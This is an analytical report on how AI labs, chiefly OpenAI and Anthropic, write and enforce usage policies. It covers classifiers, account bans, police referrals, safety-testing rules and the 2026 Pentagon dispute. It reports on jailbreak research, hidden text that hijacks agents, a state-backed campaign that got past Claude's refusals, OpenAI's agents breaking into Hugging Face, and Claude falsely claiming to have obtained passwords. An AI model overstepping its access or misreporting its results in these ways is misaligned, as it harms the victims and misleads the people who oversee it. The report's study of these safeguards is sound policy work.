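OpenAI's "Protect people" group has twelve prohibitions. Nine cover harassment, the promotion of suicide, sexual violence, terrorism, weapons, illicit goods, attacks on other people's systems or property, real-money gambling, and tools that give professional advice without a licensed professional. The other three cover unsolicited safety testing, getting around OpenAI's safeguards, and national security, law enforcement or intelligence work that OpenAI has not approved.

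Under "Respect privacy", OpenAI forbids several tools a government could use to suppress opponents, including real-time biometric identification in public places, social scoring, and predicting who will commit a crime solely from personal traits or profiling. "Keep young people safe" covers sexual exploitation and content unsuitable for minors. "Empower people" bans cheating, fraud, political campaigning, election interference, and automating high-stakes actions without human review. The last group restricts the use of OpenAI's models to train other models.

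### The few lines about catastrophe

Most of these rules have nothing to do with catastrophe. The clearest exception is the ban on "weapons development, procurement, or use", which explicitly includes both conventional weapons and CBRNE (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive) weapons. The bans on terrorism and on breaching other people's systems, including by malicious cyber activity, are also relevant. So is the ban on circumventing safeguards, since someone who wants a model's help with a nerve agent will usually have to get past them first.

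All of these address misuse, but only the rule on high-stakes actions does much about loss of control. It applies to critical infrastructure, among other areas, so it should keep a person between the model and, say, the valves of a water plant. The October 2025 version covered high-stakes "decisions". The rule now covers "actions", including transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect someone's safety or rights. The wider term suits agents, which can do damage through many small steps that nobody would call decisions. But OpenAI doesn't define human review, so an operator who clicks "approve" hundreds of times a shift might satisfy the rule.

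OpenAI doesn't rank its rules by seriousness either. The same list covers nerve gas and online poker, and the stated consequence for both is that the user may lose access or face other penalties. Losing a ChatGPT account would do little to deter a terrorist. The weapons rule is useful mainly because it lets OpenAI cut off a suspicious customer long before anyone could prove a crime.

The rule also depends on the user's purpose. If a vaccine researcher and a terrorist asked the same question about how a virus spreads, only the terrorist would be breaking the rule. OpenAI has to infer the purpose from what it can see of the conversation and the account, so the protection depends far more on OpenAI's monitoring than on the rule's wording.

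### From approving applications to monitoring users

OpenAI's usage policy ends with a changelog of 14 entries, dating back to February 2021. The early entries describe something like a licensing system, in which developers submitted their applications for approval and OpenAI told them which uses it would almost always approve and which it disallowed. In the oldest entry, OpenAI clarified that it did not permit tools that generate tweets or Instagram posts.

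On 25 October 2022 OpenAI stopped requiring developers who complied with its policies to wait for approval. On 9 November it dropped the requirement to register applications and said it would use automated and manual monitoring to find violations. Three weeks later it released ChatGPT, and more people signed up than that kind of approval process could have handled.

The advantage of prior approval in preventing catastrophe is that the company learns about a project before it starts. But it learns only what the applicant chooses to disclose, and people planning an attack don't disclose it. Monitoring lets the company see what people do, but only after they have begun.

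OpenAI merged its separate rules on uses and on content in February 2023, and in October 2025 it adopted one policy for all its products and services. The latest version partly restores the requirement for prior approval. Companies that resell direct access to OpenAI's models now need its permission, presumably because a reseller can hide the real user from OpenAI. Law enforcement customers now need permission too, as national security and intelligence customers already did.

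### What "clearer" meant in January 2024

OpenAI's changelog does not reliably show what the company used to forbid. In the entry for 10 January 2024, OpenAI said only that it had made its policies "clearer" and added more guidance for specific services. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) revealed a much larger change. Until that day, OpenAI had banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new text told users not to harm themselves or others and gave developing or using weapons as an example, but no longer mentioned the military. Screenshots of both versions in The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* confirm this.

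OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember. He declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. In a later email, he said OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Army Technology quoted the company as saying it had not been clear whether the old policy's "military" wording would have allowed such projects.

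This explanation is only partly convincing. The old wording may have left some doubt about a Pentagon-funded project to protect civilian software, but resolving it didn't require deleting the whole phrase. OpenAI could have argued openly in the changelog for a narrower ban. That case is respectable, since the open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on is worth defending whoever pays for the work. Heidy Khlaaf, then engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that the old wording plainly ruled out military use, while the new wording emphasized flexibility and compliance with the law. The change matters because much weapons development is legal.

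It is unclear how much protection the old ban gave. The Intercept reported in 2023 that OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce the ban.

| Version | Weapons | Military and national security |
|---|---|---|
| Before 10 January 2024 | OpenAI bans weapons development | OpenAI bans "military and warfare" |
| From 10 January 2024 | OpenAI bans developing or using weapons | No mention of the military |
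| From 29 October 2025 | OpenAI bans development, procurement and use, and names conventional weapons and CBRNE | National security and intelligence uses need OpenAI's approval |
| From 20 November 2026 | Same wording | Law enforcement needs approval too, and OpenAI spells out exceptions for approved partners |

Within two years, OpenAI went from forbidding military use to licensing some of it. OpenAI was more candid in its changelog entry for the latest revision than in the 2024 entry, because it mentioned the approval requirements. But it still listed the change from "decisions" to "actions" as a clarification, even though "actions" plainly covers more.

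### Exceptions for approved partners

In the latest version of OpenAI's usage policies, a clause on "OpenAI-approved use" lets the company grant a partner an exception if it thinks the otherwise forbidden use would benefit society and has appropriate safeguards. OpenAI considers who the partner is, what the partner wants to do, which safeguards apply and what the partner promises about compliance. The exception covers only that partner and that use under the approved conditions, and may require written terms. OpenAI gives the example of national security work, where its own principles on human judgment and surveillance still apply.

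Some such clause is probably unavoidable, because testing a model's defences against bioweapons requests means making those requests. OpenAI was already making such arrangements before it wrote the clause. It gave model variants with some guardrails removed to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It also switched off certain mitigations and enforcement so that the testers could probe individual parts of the system.

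OpenAI doesn't list which restrictions it may waive, and the clause doesn't require it to publish the exceptions or even count them. Readers can therefore learn from the policy what an ordinary customer may not do, but not whether a given ban has exceptions or who has received them.

Large customers' contracts can limit how the usage policies apply to them. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's standard business contract ranks the usage policies last among the documents that make up the agreement, so the order form prevails if the two conflict. Updates to the policies also don't apply to order forms that both sides signed before OpenAI told the customer of the change, except for services launched later. On those terms, a company that signed an order form in the summer of 2026 could still be working under the rules of October 2025. *We're updating our Usage Policies*, an OpenAI help page about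 the latest revision, confirms that existing agreements continue to apply, along with any express permissions in them.

### Training other models on OpenAI's outputs

OpenAI's ban on training substitutes for its models now has its own section. It covers copying answers into a training set, writing training tasks or marking schemes, building the simulated environments in which a model practises, scoring or ranking another model's answers, and choosing training data. The ban applies even if the customer does this work for someone else who trains the model. Customers also may not use unauthorized access, reverse engineering or tricks to extract "protected reasoning".

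OpenAI's safety reason for the ban is that a model's abilities can spread without its safeguards. OpenAI might spend months teaching a model to refuse requests about pathogens. If another company then trained its own model on millions of that model's answers about biology, the new model might gain much of the knowledge and none of the refusals. The company could sell the new model to anyone, and OpenAI would have no way of monitoring the buyers.

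But the rule's scope depends more on competition than on danger. A rival that wanted to train a substitute with better safeguards than OpenAI's would still need permission. A customer training a narrow model for designing toxins would probably not be building a "substitute" for ChatGPT, so this section might not apply, although the weapons ban could. OpenAI describes the section as a clarification of existing restrictions, which is partly fair, since the 2025 business contract already banned using outputs to develop models that "compete with OpenAI's products and services". The contract allows customers to train models that sort or classify data, but only if they don't distribute or sell them to others. That limit might keep a few risky tools off the market, but it looks designed mainly to protect OpenAI's sales.

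OpenAI would usually not have to choose between safety and its commercial interest, but it would if a safety-conscious competitor asked for an exception.

### The ban on unsolicited safety testing

OpenAI's usage policies ban "unsolicited safety testing" but do not define it. The rule was already in the October 2025 version. Outsiders can check many of OpenAI's claims about its safeguards only by trying to defeat them, and anyone who does so uninvited may break both this rule and the ban on circumventing safeguards.

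In the section on training, OpenAI allows "model evaluation and benchmarking" but doesn't explain where evaluation ends and safety testing begins. Measuring how well a model answers virology questions sounds like benchmarking, but measuring how easily a user can trick it into answering the dangerous ones, which is more useful to the public, sounds like safety testing.

Outside tests have filled gaps in labs' safety reporting. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without its usual safety report, the security firm SplxAI tested the model and found it three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse, according to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*. One firm's tests don't establish how dangerous a model is, but without them customers would have had even less information. Under the current wording, OpenAI could treat a similar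 test as a violation unless it had asked for one.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by 23 researchers including Longpre and Kapoor (2024), is the most developed proposal for fixing this. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws. The paper reports that companies have suspended good-faith researchers' accounts without warning, justification or a chance to appeal. Fear of suspension also affects researchers who never lose an account. Some wait to see what happens to whoever goes first, some choose harmless attacks over dangerous ones, and some share findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the paper's 23 researchers and their colleagues, so it can't show how common the problem is. But it is plausible that fear has these effects, because a researcher who loses an account also loses access for all their other work.

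Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two commitments:

- A legal safe harbour: the company would protect good-faith researchers from legal action if they follow agreed rules for disclosing what they find.
- A technical safe harbour: the company would protect researchers' accounts from suspension, either by letting trusted universities and nonprofits decide who qualifies or by offering a transparent appeal.

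In return, researchers would have to protect users' privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the company's business. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which also presents the proposal, stresses that the protection should hold even when the research exposes the company to criticism.

Criminals could claim to be researchers. Having a university vouch for people in advance would prevent much of this, though it would favour academics over unknown hobbyists. Publication is a harder problem, because it is dangerous to print in full a prompt that gets bioweapons advice out of a popular model, and the researchers admit that their field has no settled norms on whether to release such prompts.

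In March 2024, none of the seven companies compared had a full safe harbour. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Cohere had partial ones, and Google, Inflection and Midjourney had none. OpenAI's was among the broader ones because it covered academic research on model safety as well as security flaws. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both prohibited many of the methods safety researchers use, and both companies disclosed how they enforced their rules, but OpenAI had a partial appeals process and Anthropic had none.

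### Why OpenAI wants to choose its testers

OpenAI invites outside testing but has reasons for keeping control of it. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside assessors sometimes receive unreleased models, versions with fewer safeguards, or access to a model's written reasoning, all of which require strict security. Assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications to protect secrets and check the facts. It offers to pay all assessors and promises that payment never depends on the results.

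These reasons are strong for unreleased models and for versions without safeguards, which could do great damage if they leaked. They are much weaker for a model that anyone can already buy, because malicious users will test its defences with or without OpenAI's permission. OpenAI partly accepts this distinction. One of the contract excerpts it published lets researchers publish non-commercial work based on the publicly available version of its technology without OpenAI's approval. This doesn't help uninvited testers, who have no such contract.

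Since March 2026 the public has had another way to help test AI safeguards. OpenAI's (2026) Safety Bug Bounty rewards people for reporting certain faults, such as hidden text on a website that hijacks someone's AI agent at least half the time. "Jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, are generally out of scope. OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological risks in GPT-5, and researchers can apply to join them. So outsiders mostly still need an invitation to test the safeguards against the most catastrophic kinds of misuse.

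Researchers who test OpenAI's models may have more protection than the usage policy suggests. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* page lists a separate policy on reporting vulnerabilities, which defines good faith in finding them, but the usage policy's line on safety testing doesn't mention it. A cautious graduate student, or the university lawyer advising one, would read that line as a flat ban. OpenAI could fix much of this by adding a sentence that exempts good-faith testing of public models.

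### Beyond the reach of the rules

In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face. A customer whose agents did the same would have clearly violated OpenAI's usage policy, which forbids breaking into others' systems. But the policy contains no rules for how OpenAI trains or tests its models.

Someone who steals a model, or uses one from a less careful company, has not agreed to any of these rules. The rules also give victims of misuse little help. OpenAI's 2025 business contract expressly denies any rights to third parties, so if a customer broke the weapons rule and injured a thousand people, the injured could not sue under that contract and would have to rely on ordinary law.

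Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are even harder to control with terms of use. Meta's 2024 terms prohibited many of the same research methods as OpenAI's, according to Longpre and colleagues, although people could download its Llama 2 model. Meta could threaten to sue someone who broke the terms, but it could not switch off a copy on that person's computer. A user can also retrain a copy so that it no longer refuses requests.

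OpenAI faced this problem with its own open-weight model, gpt-oss. Before relying on any rules for users, it had to test whether a malicious person could train the model to reach the "High" capability level in biology or cybersecurity, the lower of the two thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. Its researchers tried to do this by training versions of gpt-oss for harmful purposes. Outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results, and OpenAI changed its procedure in response to some of their recommendations. The assessors did not repeat the experiments, because few organizations outside the major labs have the equipment and expertise to do so.

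## How labs enforce their rules on users

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT how to turn a tiny sample of a dangerous virus into enough to start an epidemic. OpenAI's usage policy forbids this, but the policy can't block the request by itself, so OpenAI also trains the model to refuse and runs programs that scan the conversation. If the request looks serious enough, OpenAI's staff may examine the whole account, close it, and in rare cases tell the police.

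### The trained refusal

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes the refusals OpenAI wants from its models and ranks every instruction a model might receive by its authority. "Root" rules come only from the Spec, and nobody can override them in a conversation, so neither users nor paying business customers are supposed to be able to get weapons instructions from a model. Below the root rules are OpenAI's system-level rules, then the instructions of developers who build on the models, then users' requests, and finally guidelines, which are weak defaults that context alone can displace. For example, a user can get the model to swear by asking it to talk like a pirate.

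OpenAI's weapons ban is a root rule. The model must not give detailed, actionable steps for creating, obtaining or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, even if the user says the question is historical. When information also has legitimate uses, the model should answer factually but leave out step-by-step instructions and calculations. In one of the company's examples, a user asks whether the American government regulates Ebola as a dangerous pathogen, and the model says yes. In another, a user with a small sample of a pathogen asks how to make more of it, and the model refuses.

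Unlike OpenAI's usage policy, which depends on the user's purpose, this rule depends on what the answer contains. A model can judge an answer's content much better than a user's purpose, but under this rule it also refuses honest scientists.

OpenAI's rewrite of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 changed little for someone who asks for a weapon. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, found the most serious prohibitions unchanged and the ranking of instructions fundamentally the same. Most of the important changes concern models that act on their own. OpenAI moved its rule on controlling side effects from root level to user level, where a user can override it. It also added a root rule that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless told otherwise, even when a task looks like a test. The Hugging Face break-in is a likely reason for this addition.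 Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) adds that the new version has explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction.

OpenAI doesn't ask its models to work out what would be best for the world. It says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously", because otherwise OpenAI would be settling moral questions for everybody. This makes refusals more predictable. It also gives a model less reason to object to something terrible that no rule anticipated, though OpenAI now asks models to account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Anthropic puts more weight on the model's character in the equivalent document for its Claude models.

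A model usually refuses the requests it was trained to refuse, but not always, however well OpenAI writes the Spec. People have found ways around the refusals of every major model, so labs add checks that work even when the model fails to refuse.

### Classifiers

Classifiers can score what the user writes, what the model answers, or both. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the report on testing and safeguards published with that model, describes a two-stage system for biology. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology. A slower reasoning model then reads those and decides whether the answer falls into a dangerous category, in which case the system can block it. The fast stage saves money, since running the slower model on every conversation would be very expensive.

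Checking answers as well as questions helps because a harmless-looking question can produce a harmful answer. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested 10,000 machine-written attack prompts on a Claude model, and 86% succeeded without classifiers, compared with 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased computing use by about 24% and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. Anthropic ran these tests itself on a prototype, and determined people write more inventive attacks than the machine-written ones.

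### Why nearly all alarms are false

When a product has an enormous number of users and almost none of them are dangerous, a classifier with an error rate well under 1% can still flag far more harmless users than dangerous ones. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose a service has 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom 1 in 10 million, or 120 people, want to cause mass harm. If its classifier catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, it flags about 119 dangerous users and 1.2 million harmless ones.

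| | People seeking mass harm | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 120 | About 1.2 billion |
| Flagged | About 119 | About 1.2 million |
| Not flagged | About 1 | About 1.199 billion |

A flagged user has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous. Raising the catch rate to 100% would catch one more dangerous user a week without reducing the 1.2 million false alarms. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10 million for even half of the flags to be correct.

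Reviewing every flag for five minutes would take 100,000 hours a week, the work of 2,500 full-time staff, and only about one file in 10,000 would be a real case. Reviewers stop paying attention when real cases are that rare, so the company needs a second automated filter before any human looks. If that filter kept 99% of the dangerous users and cleared 99% of the innocent ones, about 118 real cases and 12,000 false ones would remain, which 25 reviewers could handle. But this assumes that the two filters make different mistakes, and a virologist or a thriller writer could easily set off both every week.

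Automatic bans would be far worse than automatic blocking. A student whose answer is wrongly blocked loses a few minutes, but someone who is wrongly banned can lose years of saved work, and this service would impose 1.2 million wrongful bans to remove 119 people. It makes sense to let software block single answers but require human review before closing an account on suspicion of planning violence.

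The 99% figure is also generous, because it assumes that dangerous users behave like the examples the classifier learned from. Some will try to evade the classifier, and they are probably the more competent ones.

### Reviewing, closing and reopening accounts

A reviewer who can see an account's history has much better evidence than a classifier that scores one exchange, because ten questions that each look like coursework may together reveal a plan. OpenAI's reviewers decide whether the user broke the usage policies and whether the case warrants telling the police, according to a letter from the company's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026).

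In its policies, OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access when it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. That low bar is appropriate for a precaution, but the company will sometimes be wrong, so appeals are important. OpenAI promises to "work to make things right" after a mistake, but in its usage policies it sets no deadline and mentions no outside reviewer.

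Banned users can also return by opening new accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of a probably Russian propaganda operation that the company had dealt with before. The operation seemed to be using ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video models. A ban by one company does little to stop people from using another's models, so OpenAI shares some of its findings with other firms. It also receives leads from them, and its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) credits WhatsApp with the lead that exposed a Cambodia-based gang running investment and romance scams.

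### When to warn the police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a local secondary school, and then herself, DW reported. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The attack was far below any lab's or legislator's definition of a catastrophe, but OpenAI would use much the same process on someone planning one as it used on the shooter.

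OpenAI's automated system detected the British Columbia mass shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, a human reviewed it, and OpenAI banned it. The company confirmed in CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) that staff had considered telling the police. OpenAI decided not to because its rule required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and it concluded that the account didn't show one.

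It is less certain how much the staff disagreed. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* says that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the activity, that some wanted to contact the police, and that the company's leaders overruled them. Edelson is a law firm that sues technology companies, so it has an interest in the version that looks worst for OpenAI, although it was drawing on press reports.

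OpenAI was also slow to act after the shooting. According to Seek Your Sounds, the provincial government said that OpenAI met its officials the next day, at a meeting arranged beforehand, but did not mention the account and did not ask for a police contact until the day after that. MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the police confirmed OpenAI then contacted them. Altman later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police earlier. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

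O'Leary wrote in her letter of 26 February that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user may be about to commit violence without discussing the target, means and timing with a chatbot. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help with hard cases. She said OpenAI would refer the killer's account under the new criteria if it discovered the account today. She also disclosed that the killer had a second account, which OpenAI found only after the killer's name became public, despite having a system meant to catch banned users who return. OpenAI promised a direct line to the Canadian police, better detection of repeat offenders and regular reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use.

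In the letter, O'Leary says the work with outside experts on the criteria began "several months ago", which suggests that it started before the shooting. If the looser criteria were already in force by then, OpenAI could have applied them to the accounts it had banned for violence over the previous year, and the company says this account would have qualified. Reviewing old cases is tedious, but there are far fewer of them than new alerts in a single week.

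There are good reasons not to report everyone to the police. OpenAI argued that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person. Some people who tell a chatbot their violent fantasies are also frightened of themselves and want to talk. If they expected a police visit, many would stop talking, and OpenAI would lose the chance to steer them towards help. False alarms are also a problem here, though a less severe one, because reviewers have already discarded most of the innocent cases.

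Child sexual abuse material is much simpler to deal with than planned violence. American law requires online services to report it when they become aware of it, and OpenAI reports it to a national clearing house. The material is itself the evidence, whereas a referral about planned violence is a prediction about what someone will do.

Still, the old rule was bad, mainly because of the word "imminent". That word suits a threat such as a man saying he will shoot his neighbour tonight. Someone who wanted to build a biological weapon might spend a year on it, and for nearly all of that year the attack would not be imminent. A threshold based on how serious and credible a plan is, with less weight on its date, would suit catastrophic misuse much better. O'Leary's description is closer to this, but she still refers to "potential risk of imminent violence".

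OpenAI hasn't said how many accounts its staff review for violence, how many they refer to the police, or how many of the people referred turn out to be dangerous. Without these figures, outsiders can't judge whether it now reports too much or too little. OpenAI committed in the letter to being transparent about its reporting to the police, but nothing in the letter lets Canada enforce that commitment.

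### Identity checks and tiered access

Refusing every question about viruses or software flaws would hold back the people who make vaccines and fix software. The labs have therefore begun to sort users by who they are and give more help to those they trust.

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a cybersecurity programme, in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity, companies can request access for a whole team, and researchers who need a more permissive model can apply to an invitation-only tier. Everyone in the programme remains subject to OpenAI's usage policies. Anthropic was more restrictive with Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026, it gave selected organizations access for defensive work through Project Glasswing rather than releasing the model publicly.

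When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced a special access programme that offers vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences a less restricted version of the model. In this kind of programme, the lab vets the institution as well as the person, because a university or drug company has its own biosafety rules and stands to lose if the model is misused.

Such programmes reduce false alarms. If 90% of the 1.2 million false flags in the example came from professionals whom the company could vet in advance, only 120,000 would remain. Verifying identity also makes bans harder to evade, because a banned user can get a new email address more easily than a new passport. When the Tumbler Ridge killer came back, OpenAI had little identifying information because the account was anonymous.

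An identity check can't establish what someone intends. In 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists. The FBI concluded that the culprit was a scientist at the US army's biodefence laboratory, who would have passed any identity check. A hostile government can set up a plausible company as cover for its hackers. Verified accounts are also worth stealing. So the lab has to keep monitoring trusted users, and arguably should monitor them more closely than others, because the model refuses fewer of their requests.

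The checks also shut out some people who deserve access. An independent researcher in Nairobi may not have an employer the lab recognizes or a way to get onto an invitation list. The checks are probably worth this unfairness for the most dangerous biology, where few people need detailed help and one mistake could kill thousands. They are harder to justify for routine security work, which small organizations need at least as much as big ones.

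### How well the barriers hold

Outside testers still get past labs' safeguards, though it takes them longer than it used to. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of forbidden requests, in every system it tested. Its experts took about 10 minutes to find one for biological misuse on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

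Anthropic got a similar result when it invited the public to attack its prototype classifiers in February 2025. The 339 participants tried to extract answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. After five days and more than 300,000 messages, four had extracted answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

A safeguard that takes seven hours of expert work to break would stop a casual user but hardly slow a government. It does help against people whose skill and resources fall between those two, particularly because each failed attempt gives the company another chance to notice the account. Safeguards on the model and monitoring of accounts therefore protect better together than either would alone. These figures are from 2025, and the labs have changed their models and safeguards several times since, so the figures are better evidence of a pattern than of how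 long any current model would resist an attack.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used the company's Claude Code tool to attack roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. The hackers had bypassed Claude's training to refuse such work. Anthropic believes with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, while humans stepped in at four to six decision points in each campaign.

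Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organizations and brought in the authorities. That was quick for espionage, which often goes unnoticed for months, but the intrusions had already succeeded, and banning the hackers could not recover what they had taken. A similar delay could do more harm if the attacker were seeking instructions for making a pathogen, because they might already have the instructions and no longer need the account.

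The evidence in this case comes almost entirely from Anthropic, and some security researchers complained that it hadn't published the technical traces that would let others check. Anthropic did report that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, which made its product look worse. The company considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but better models would remove it.

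### What the threat reports count

Since February 2024, OpenAI has published reports on the misuse it catches. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025) states that by October 2025 the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its usage policies. That is about two a month, and each network may involve many accounts. The networks' activities included attempts by governments to control their populations, scams, malicious cyber activity and covert propaganda.

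In February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reported that the company had banned accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network that used ChatGPT to translate posts and write batches of short comments for other accounts to publish. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covered two clusters of accounts, probably from China. The operators asked ChatGPT for social media posts and for code to automate logins. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), they also asked it to polish internal work reports that revealed their security precautions.

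These reports show that OpenAI investigates misuse and closes accounts, including those run by states, and other companies can use the details. They provide much less evidence about catastrophe, because hardly any of the published cases resemble an attempt to kill large numbers of people. Few people may try, or refusals may put them off early. Those who do try may be careful, or OpenAI may keep such cases confidential for good reasons. The reports can't show which explanation is right, because a company can only report what it caught.

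The same problem affects the reassuring claim by Nimmo and colleagues that the people they ban are using AI to speed up old methods and not gaining "novel offensive capability". This may well be true of those people, but operators who ask a chatbot to edit their secret reports are presumably easier to catch than average, so they are a poor guide to what the most skilled can do. Anthropic's account of GTG-1002, published a month later, describes hackers who relied mostly on standard tools, which fits the claim. But running attacks on 30 organizations with so little human labour is arguably a new capability.

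Labs learn about the misuse they missed mostly from other people. OpenAI learned of the second Tumbler Ridge account because the police had named a suspect, and of the Cambodian gang because WhatsApp told it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such activity is seldom confined to one platform, so other companies' findings could be used to estimate how much OpenAI misses. If WhatsApp and others independently identified 20 networks that used ChatGPT, and OpenAI had already banned 15 of them, that would suggest a catch rate of about 75%. The estimate would be rough, since some networks are easier for everybody to spot, and it would be a poor guide to how often OpenAI catches a lone user with a biology question and no social media accounts. But OpenAI could calculate it from tips it already receives, and it would be more informative than another count of bans.

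## When the customer is a government: the Pentagon disputes of 2026

OpenAI loses almost nothing by banning a scammer. A government is much harder to police, because it can cancel a lab's contracts, tell other companies to stop buying from the lab and change the laws the lab has to obey. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, did the first two to Anthropic after the company refused to drop two of its usage rules.

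### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov. Anthropic gave the department looser rules than it gave ordinary customers, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare" (roughly, weapons that choose and attack targets without a person). For a long time the department seemed content with this. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

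That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on weapons and surveillance. Chief executive Dario Amodei defended the weapons restriction mainly on technical grounds, arguing that Claude couldn't yet do the job reliably and that a mistake could be very grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

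On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and about an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. No American company had received that label before, according to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest essay by anonymous readers of the blog. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours.

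Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two limits. It couldn't see the department's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model once the department had it. Judge Rita Lin called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". The department still fought hard to remove it, which suggests that written terms matter to a government even when the supplier can't monitor compliance.

### Two courts and two laws

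Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. One, section 3252 of the military code, concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin ruled for Anthropic under that law on 27 August (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing beforehand.

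Lin was particularly struck by how the officials behaved at the time. Emil Michael, an under secretary, called Anthropic "hostile" in the four-page memo he wrote to justify the designation. Two days later he emailed Amodei about their draft contract to say "I think we are very close here." In April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the department, began deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model, which it would be unlikely to do if it believed the company was a saboteur.

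The other law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which challenges go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic lost there by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority read the law as covering any supplier that might manipulate a product to deny its functions. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had no kill switch, but the department would need new versions of Claude, which Anthropic trains.

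Some of the evidence against Anthropic was an ordinary safety refusal. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the majority relied partly on the fact that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin also examined what appears to be the same incident. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, which declined some prompts, and Anthropic worked promptly with the agency and others to fix the problem. Every leading lab trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, and the ruling lets the Pentagon count such refusals against a supplier.

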